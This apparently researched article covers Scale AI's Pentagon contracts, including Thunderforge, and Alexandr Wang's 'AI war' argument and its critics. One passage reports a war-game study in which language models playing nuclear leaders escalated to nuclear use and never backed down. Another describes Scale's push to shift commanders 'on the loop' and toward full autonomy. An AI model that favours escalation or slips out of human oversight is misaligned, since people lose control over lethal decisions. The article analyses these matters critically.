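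When CNBC covered Thunderforge, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected to military AI deals in general. She said that a company selling the technology cannot see how the military uses it, and that even a summary of social media posts could help someone identify people to kill. Her objection would apply even if Thunderforge worked perfectly. It is weaker against Scale than against companies that promise their AI will do no harm, because Scale openly sells tools for war.

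The fear of escalation has some experimental support. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, describes 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, the models chose from actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model ever chose to give way, although some reduced the level of violence.

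Payne's result is weak evidence of what a commander would do with a planning aid, because his models had sole authority over imaginary countries in crises he had designed to put nuclear weapons in play. It matters more for the war-gaming step, because when Thunderforge automates a war game, software also has to choose the enemy's moves. If the model playing the enemy never backs down, restraint will look useless in every run, and planners may favour striking early because of how the model behaves rather than how the real adversary would. Researchers are still working out how far to trust AI in this role. George Mason University's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a NATO war game set in the Arctic that tested whether AI could imitate an adversary well enough to help with crisis planning.

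### The answer on human supervision

DIU's request for proposals called for faster planning "while maintaining rigor and human judgment". But CNBC counted eight references to speed in DIU's announcement of the award and found that DIU, unlike Scale, had not highlighted human oversight. Scale promised that the agents would work "always under human oversight".

Scale has since described that oversight differently. In the white paper *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, Tadross and Jonker (2026) argued for moving commanders from "in the loop" to "on the loop". Dan Tadross now runs Scale's public sector business, and Jared Jonker works on its agentic warfare projects. They use "in the loop" to mean that a person reviews the data behind every decision, which they call a fatal bottleneck. A commander "on the loop" sets the aim and oversees the agents' work. They insist that this does not surrender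 human control. They go further for some military systems, which they say "may need to operate with full autonomy for extended periods" when an enemy jams communications.

For a planning aid, the two positions are closer than they sound, because no plan is carried out until a commander approves it, and Scale still says that the commander decides. The practical difference is that a person on the loop checks fewer of the intermediate steps in the staff work beforehand. That strengthens the case for independent testing, and Scale concedes in the same white paper that the standard measures of AI reliability "remain immature".

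### The later contracts

Scale won two larger agreements within months of Thunderforge. The first came from the Army Research Laboratory in August 2025 and was worth $99 million, according to Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege*. The second came from the CDAO that September, and in May 2026 the office raised the agreement's ceiling from $100 million to $500 million. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reported that the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the "Super Intelligence Office" in November 2026.

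| Contract | Ceiling | Money known to be committed |
|---|---|---|
| Thunderforge, March 2025 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Army Research Laboratory, August 2025 | $99.5 million | $2.3 million, three weeks after the award |
| CDAO, September 2025 | $500 million, originally $100 million | $40.7 million, at the award |

The commitments in the table date from the first weeks of each contract, so the current totals are probably higher. Kathryn Harris, Scale's head of defense, gave no newer figure in *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million* (2026), but wrote that demand had "exceeded the original ceiling". Tadross made a slightly weaker claim in Bloomberg Law's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026), that the Pentagon was "pushing the limits" of the first agreement. Neither statement shows that the Pentagon had spent $100 million in eight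 months, since demand can include orders that offices have only discussed.

Still, this agreement is a much better sign of demand than the 2022 one, under which Scale has received no money. Scale is the only vendor, and the agreement came with funding. Any part of the department can order Scale's labelling, Donovan or custom software without a new competition by sending funds to a central contracting office, and the CDAO pays part of the cost. Harris listed customers in the Army, Navy and Marine Corps, as well as defense agencies.

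### How much of the business is defense?

Procurement records that Jeans and Cai examined for Forbes showed $90 million in public government contracts between 2020 and the third quarter of 2023. That averages $24 million a year, or about 3% of the $750 million annual rate that Scale's revenue had reached by late 2023. Most of that revenue growth had come from RLHF work for AI developers.

The 3% makes defense look smaller than it was for most of the period, because it compares an average over nearly four years with the sales rate at the very end. Forbes' *Inside Scale AI's Business After Meta's Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026) reports that Scale said it took in just under $1 billion in 2025, $870 million in 2024 and $2.5 billion in its whole history. That leaves roughly $630 million for all the years through 2023, and $90 million is about 14% of that. The estimate is rough because contract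 values differ from revenue, but government work was plainly a substantial sideline before the boom in language models.

Secret contracts would raise either percentage. Brennan told Forbes in early 2024 that federal revenue had grown 160% since 2021. But the company's overall revenue rate had tripled in less than two years, so the government's share of revenue was probably falling just as Scale was becoming known as a defense company.

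Scale does not publish defense revenue for 2025. If the Pentagon spent all $500 million of the new agreement over five years, Scale would receive an average of $100 million a year, about a tenth of its 2025 revenue.

### After Meta's investment

Meta paid $14.3 billion for its 49% stake in Scale in June 2025, valuing the company at about $29 billion. Wang took roughly ten Scale employees with him to Meta's new superintelligence lab. The deal worried Scale's other large customers because Scale prepared their training data, and Meta, a rival, might learn from it what they were building.

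Within days OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing out its work with Scale. *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) reported that OpenAI had started to withdraw before the investment because it needed more specialised expertise, and that Scale had supplied only a small fraction of its data. Reuters reported that Google also planned to leave. Meta's stake therefore explains only part of the lost business. Scale laid off staff in July.

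Jason Droege, previously Scale's chief strategy officer, became interim chief executive. He shifted investment from labelling towards AI applications for large organisations, including Cisco, Ernst & Young and the US military. Government work made sense after the deal because the Pentagon has no commercial AI model to protect from Meta. In September 2025 Droege told Axios that applications brought in $200 million to $300 million from companies and governments, and called the data business "very, very large". Scale survived the departures, and its revenue rose by about 15% that year, more slowly than in 2023.

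In July 2026 Scale named Francis deSouza as its permanent chief executive. He had been chief operating officer of Google Cloud and before that ran the genomics company Illumina. Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, read the choice as a turn to corporate customers and reported that applications were on course to overtake the data business within 18 months. DeSouza spoke at the time about companies that "want help" with AI. A board that saw the military as Scale's main market would more likely have looked for someone with a defense background, although the appointment does not mean that Scale is leaving defense, and Google Cloud also sells to the Pentagon.

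### Former customers as competitors

Google and OpenAI, which used to buy training data from Scale, now sell AI directly to the Pentagon through the GenAI.mil portal, as does xAI. The portal is meant for more than three million military and civilian staff and contractors. Anthropic's Claude is not on it because the company insisted on limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Vincent reported that the Pentagon refused them. US Central Command had nonetheless used Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System during Operation Epic Fury, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026).

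Scale keeps some advantages. The portal's versions of ChatGPT and Grok are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data, while Scale offers its products on secret and top secret networks. It also labels military imagery, which a chatbot subscription does not include. But Scale relies on other companies for language models, including Microsoft for Thunderforge and Google and Meta for Donovan. As those companies sell more to the Pentagon directly, Scale has to justify its fee with the agents, data and testing it adds to their models.

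## Alexandr Wang's "AI war" argument and its critics

From 2022 until he joined Meta in 2025, Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, argued publicly that the United States was in an "AI war" with China, that it was falling behind, and that its military had to spend far more on AI. Scale was selling software to the Pentagon at the time. Much of Washington moved towards his view. By late 2026, his main public warning had become that people might lose control of AI altogether.

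### The 2018 trip to China

Wang traces his concern to a 2018 tour of Chinese AI companies that one of Scale's investors organised. In a talk at CSIS, a Washington think tank, published as *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang on Securing U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), he recalled that "a hundred percent of them" were focused on facial recognition and surveillance, and that they were very good at it. That can't be literally right, because Jeans and Cai reported that the tour included ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, whose main products were news and video apps. But some Chinese companies did sell facial recognition to the state, and Wang later named four whose algorithms tracked Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

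Wang told the CSIS audience that investors and employees had doubted the move into defense, and that some employees had left over it. Google had recently given up Project Maven after staff protests, so a staff backlash was a real risk. Three former employees gave Forbes a less idealistic account, saying Wang expected government contracts to be easy money. He may well have believed both that the work mattered and that it would be profitable.

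### The 2022 essay

Wang set out the full argument in November 2022 in *The AI War and How to Win It*. He expected AI to decide future wars because software would choose targets, plan operations and steer swarms of drones faster than people could. He argued that whoever led in AI this decade would dominate militarily and economically for the next 50 years, and that China was moving faster than the United States.

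He explained China's speed with the "innovator's dilemma", the business theory that successful companies keep improving their established products and neglect the new technology that later replaces them. America's established products are aircraft carriers and fighter jets. China has a smaller defense industry to protect, and its 2017 national AI plan called the technology a chance for "leapfrog development".

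Much of Wang's technical evidence came from image recognition. Chinese companies and universities held the top five places on COCO, a standard public test, and four of the top five in a 2022 contest to find objects in hazy aerial images. This is good evidence about Chinese research, but a leaderboard ranks only the methods that people choose to enter, and a winning method still has to be made to work in a drone. Wang also cited war games in which the United States kept losing to China, though he admitted that AI was not the reason. He blamed the losses on China's strength in intelligence, cyber and electronic warfare, and on American ships and aircraft that did not suit the Pacific.

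Wang's claim about 50 years of dominance has the least support. He grew up in Los Alamos, where his parents worked at the national laboratory, and he cited the atomic bomb as his precedent, crediting it with much of the relative peace since 1945. But America's monopoly on the bomb lasted four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, and for most of that peace two hostile powers could destroy each other.

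Wang made four recommendations. The Pentagon should build "data supremacy" by keeping and preparing the data its ships, aircraft and sensors record, most of which it was throwing away. It should move 25% of its budget to "AI-enabled capabilities" by 2032. It should fund large projects, which he called AI Grand Challenges, in fields such as battle planning and target recognition for missiles, and quickly raise its AI spending tenfold. It should also train commanders to use AI.

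Theft is the weak point in the data recommendation. In a 2024 ChinaTalk interview, *Scale's Alex Wang on the US-China AI Race*, the analyst Jordan Schneider asked how America could keep a lasting lead in something that spies can copy. Wang largely conceded the point, saying there is "no chance of building a national advantage" if rivals steal the laboratories' secrets. He mentioned a Google engineer, by then under arrest, who had pasted code into a notes app, exported it as a PDF and walked out. Security therefore has to come before data supremacy, but the four recommendations did not include it.

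The budget target is hard to assess because Wang did not define an AI-enabled capability. A quarter of the American defense budget he quoted would be $173 billion, nearly as much as China's entire official budget and more than 130 times his highest estimate of what the Pentagon then spent on AI. The real change could be much smaller, though. If a fighter jet with AI target recognition counts at its full price, the Pentagon could get much of the way to 25% by adding software to aircraft it already planned to buy.

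### The spending claim

Wang wrote that China was spending ten times as much on military AI as the United States, after adjusting for the size of the two budgets. His own figures, for 2020, give a smaller gap:

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI spending | $1.6 to 2.7 billion | $0.8 to 1.3 billion |
| Defense budget | $178 billion | $693 billion |
| AI share of budget | 0.90 to 1.52% | 0.12 to 0.19% |

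The comparison divides one share by the other:

ratio = (China's AI spending ÷ China's budget) ÷ (US AI spending ÷ US budget)

The ratio of China's spending share to America's is 7.8 using the low estimates for both countries and 8.1 using the high ones. It could be as low as 4.8, if China's spending was at the bottom of its range and America's at the top, or as high as 13.1 in the opposite case. Wang's figure of ten probably comes from rounding the low shares to 1% and 0.1% before dividing.

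The ranges are wide because the underlying estimates are uncertain. Analysts have to decide what counts as AI, and neither military publishes its secret programmes. Outside analysts also generally think China's official budget leaves out some military spending. If the true budget was 40% larger and the AI estimate was right, the ratio would fall below six. China would still devote several times the American share to AI, so Wang's claim that it spends proportionally more is better supported than his specific figure.

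Wang's 2022 figures put China's spending at about twice America's in absolute terms. The following July, according to Time, he told Congress that China was spending three times more. His earlier figures give a ratio of three only if one compares an estimate near the top of the Chinese range with one near the bottom of the American range.

### From Congress to a newspaper advertisement

With that testimony to a House Armed Services subcommittee, Wang took his argument to people who write the defense budget. He called AI "China's Apollo project" and, as AFCEA's *AI* reported, compared its likely impact to that of nuclear weapons. He also repeated the complaint that the Pentagon collected enormous amounts of data its staff could not use. The official record, the House Armed Services Committee's *Man and Machine*, includes his 2022 essay.

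The chairman, Wisconsin Republican Mike Gallagher, was receptive to Wang. According to WisPolitics, Gallagher said he was convinced that if the Chinese Communist Party won the AI competition, it would "likely use that technology for evil". A security columnist at The Cipher Brief found Wang easier to understand than other speakers on the subject.

On January 21, 2025, the day after Donald Trump's second inauguration, Wang took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post. In it, he told the president that "America must win the AI war" and directed readers to a five-point plan. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Scale AI CEO to Trump*, that the government put 90% of its AI investment into algorithms, including academic research, and 10% into computing power and data. He wanted 60% for computing power, 30% for data and 10% for algorithms, which he said was closer to how private companies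 invest. He also asked for less red tape on energy projects and for the government to use AI itself. He wanted sensible safety standards but said that American leadership, not safety, should be "the number one goal".

Wang told Albergotti that a country's computing power would be directly related to the strength of its AI. He was more cautious by the CSIS talk that May. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba had used far less computing power to build models that he considered "certainly on par" with America's best. He said people had oversimplified the problem by treating a lead in chips as a lead in AI. He also cited an analysis of a new Huawei system with twice the capacity of Nvidia's leading one and five times the power consumption. The Huawei system therefore needs two and a half times as much electricity for the same computing, which China can supply because it adds power stations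 so quickly.

Wang said at CSIS that people had considered his views "quite hawkish" in 2022 and 2023, but that they were now "somewhat mainstream". His host, Gregory Allen, agreed. Allen had worked in the Pentagon's AI office and had criticised Google's withdrawal from Maven at the time, so he reached the position independently. CSIS itself was less independent of Scale, since its researchers had worked with the company on using AI in war games.

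### How the forecasts have held up

The 2022 essay contains several claims with dates attached. This is how they stand in December 2026:

| Claim or proposal | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese language models are at most a year behind | 2022 onwards | Doubtful at first, later right |
| China could invade Taiwan as soon as 2023 | 2023 | Did not happen |
| High risk of an invasion within five years | November 2027 | Open |
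| AI outfights human commanders in under ten years | November 2032 | Open |
| 25% of the defense budget for AI-enabled capabilities | 2032 | Open, and a proposal rather than a forecast |

Wang's evidence on language models was GLM-130B, a Chinese model from August 2022 that outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3. But GPT-3 came out in 2020, which suggests China was about two years behind, and OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4 four months after Wang's essay. China then closed most of the gap. By the time of the ChinaTalk interview, Schneider considered Chinese models "basically as good as the American ones". The best Chinese models now trail the best American ones by some months, which is within Wang's limit.

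The date of 2023 for Taiwan came from Admiral Michael Gilday, then head of the US Navy, and Wang offered it only as a possibility. His own forecast of a "high risk" is harder to score. Suppose he meant a 50% chance over five years, spread evenly. The chance of getting through the first four years without an invasion is:

0.5^(4/5) = 57%

For a forecaster who put the five-year risk at 10%, the same calculation gives a 92% chance of four years without an invasion. The four years without one therefore favour the lower forecast, but only by a factor of 1.6, and the five-year period has a year left.

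Wang based his argument about AI commanders on games. The AI system CICERO had just reached human level at Diplomacy, in which players negotiate with and deceive one another. Unlike war, Diplomacy has fixed rules and a clear winner. No public evidence shows AI beating experienced officers at commanding real forces. It would still be rash to dismiss the predicted date. Wang recalled at CSIS that around 2016 he and other researchers expected AI to need 30 to 50 years to beat the best competitive mathematicians, and that it took less than ten.

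### Does talk of war feed an arms race?

A month after the advertisement, Wang defended it at Web Summit Qatar, a technology conference in Doha. Felix Salmon of Axios asked the audience whether it agreed with Wang. TechCrunch's *Web Summit attendees aren't buying Scale AI CEO's push for America* (2025) reported that most people did not, and All Global News' *Web Summit* reported that two hands were raised in support. Wang replied that countries would have to choose between American models, which support free speech, and Chinese ones, which may be censored by the government.

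A show of hands in one room is weak evidence of world opinion. As TRT World pointed out, the audience was neither American nor Western and had little reason to want an American victory. But Scale was looking for customers among such people. Axios' *Global AI fight* (2025) noted that the company had announced a deal with the Qatari government that same week and that being American was no longer necessarily an advantage for a company selling abroad.

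The more serious objection is that war language makes the contest more dangerous, because each government sees the other's preparations as a threat and responds with more of its own. In his essay, for example, Wang treated China's plans and spending as proof that America had to act, then proposed spending about as much on AI-enabled weapons as China's entire military budget. A Chinese planner who read the essay would have had at least as good a reason to ask for more money.

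Wang answers that the race began before he described it. China published its AI plan in 2017, and he told CSIS that the Chinese Communist Party had "laid the stakes out more clearly than anybody else". He added that the Chinese military had signed more than 81 contracts with language-model companies in the previous year. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks milder American language would stop China, but it does less to show that an American build-up makes America safer, since that depends on what China does next.

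Other critics doubt that "race" is the right word. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, compared the alarm over DeepSeek in 2025 with the American reaction to the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957, and argued that the preoccupation with who is winning leaves basic questions unasked. Chang Che, in the New Yorker essay *There Is No A.I. "Race"*, argued that the first to innovate rarely wins. Bauschard (2026) raised some of those unasked questions in *The Race to What?*, a response to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He asked which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long, and why people treat models as decisive when factories, energy and alliances also win wars. He accepted that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

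These questions also apply to Wang's claim about 50 years of dominance, and he has answered them only in part. In the ChinaTalk interview, he proposed comparing chip production. Nvidia was making about a million AI chips a quarter and Huawei about 100,000, and he said America should worry once that ratio fell to about three to one. He has offered no comparable measure of how a lead in AI models becomes a military advantage.

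### Self-interest and the TikTok deal

Wang's advice would have helped his company. Scale prepares data, and he put data first among his recommendations. He listed AI battle planning among the Grand Challenges, and Scale later won the Thunderforge contract to build it. In 2025 he proposed a spending split that would have raised data's share of federal AI investment from less than 10% to 30%.

Wang disclosed the connection in his 2022 essay, which mentions Scale's work for the Pentagon and promises new products in the coming months. Donovan followed in May 2023. Some of his advice also favoured other companies. His 2025 split would give the largest share to computing power, which Scale does not sell, and another of his Grand Challenges was finding software vulnerabilities, which was not Scale's main business. Albergotti called it a "huge mistake" to dismiss the proposals as self-interested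 hype. Wang's interest is a good reason to check his figures, such as the tenfold spending gap, but it does not show whether the Pentagon was neglecting its data. Officials there had reached a similar view by May 2021, when the deputy secretary of defense ordered the department to make better use of its data.

The TikTok deal is more awkward for Wang because it concerns his own conduct towards China. Jeans and Cai reported that in autumn 2022 he pursued a deal for Scale to provide insights for TikTok's advertisers. The pilot was worth less than $1 million, but he thought a larger contract could be huge. Some executives feared that Scale would lose government business if it worked for a Chinese-owned company under a national security review. Wang pushed the deal through anyway, and a former member of Scale's federal team said he "disregarded our concerns."

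Scale dropped the deal less than a month after it began, after Forbes revealed that ByteDance planned to track American citizens through the app. Wang said that "no data or money was ever exchanged with TikTok". Bill Evanina, the US government's former head of counterintelligence, called any such deal a bad decision on security grounds and thought Scale had "averted a catastrophe" by backing out.

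ByteDance was one of the companies whose work had alarmed Wang in 2018, yet he tried to win its business the same autumn that he published his call to arms. Advertising analysis is very different from helping the Chinese military, and Wang could be inconsistent and still be right about China. But the episode suggests that he was willing to set his principle aside when a contract looked large enough, at least until the publicity turned bad.

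### "Superintelligence Strategy"

In March 2025, two months after the advertisement, Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper with a different emphasis. He wrote it with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Time's *Former Scale AI CEO Alexandr Wang on AI's Potential and Its 'Deficiencies'* quotes their view that it would be "the most precarious technological development since the nuclear bomb".

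The three authors opposed a race for a monopoly on superintelligence. If one country came close, they argued, its rivals would have strong reasons to sabotage the project by hacking it or, in the extreme case, by bombing its data centres. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In simplified form, a rival has reason to attack when:

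p × L > C

Here p is the chance that the project succeeds, L is what the rival would lose if it succeeded, and C is what the rival would lose by attacking, including through retaliation. The "overwhelming advantage" that Wang recommended in 2022 increases L, which makes an attack more likely.

The paper still favors competition between countries. It supports making AI chips in America and adopting AI in the armed forces, both of which a country can do without seeking a monopoly. But the claim that one winner will dominate for 50 years is the kind of belief that would drive a government to seek a monopoly. Wang had not abandoned it two months after the paper, when he again said at CSIS that AI might have a "winner-take-all sort of dynamic".

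In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted the premise that the imminent arrival of superintelligence would threaten the power of everyone not developing it. Deterrence requires each side to know how close the other is to superintelligence. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether a data centre is training a superintelligence or serving a chatbot.

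### What Wang has argued since joining Meta

On November 22, 2026, two days after an Anthropic mathematician announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's Claude model, Wang posted an essay called "Superintelligence is Arriving". He wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds ever better versions of itself. He called building an atomic bomb "a homework problem" compared with the new proof (Lichtenberg, 2026, *'Superintelligence is arriving'*). He also attacked the "lazy thinking" of people in the industry who treat superintelligence as inevitable (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*).

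Within hours, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, cited the essay to support a ban on superintelligence. Faisal (2026) writes in *Meta's AI Chief Says Superintelligence Is Arriving* that Wang had not called for a halt. In a follow-up, Wang said that Meta had delayed its Muse models for months and that Mark Zuckerberg wanted all laboratories to use most of their computing power to serve customers instead of improving AI with AI. Like Wang's advice to the Pentagon, the proposal would suit his employer, which already has billions of users.

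The new warning is hard to reconcile with the old one. If the winner of the AI race dominates for decades, a country that limits self-improvement gives up that dominance unless its rivals accept the same limit, and Chinese laboratories are pursuing self-improvement too. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) noted that one of them, Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". It also reported that the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal had warned that AI could threaten human survival, although some readers took this as the journal's own opinion and not a change of policy. Days later, Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but gave no details. Wang's 2026 argument depends on such an agreement, which would require the two sides of his "AI war" to trust each other's promises or find a way to check them.
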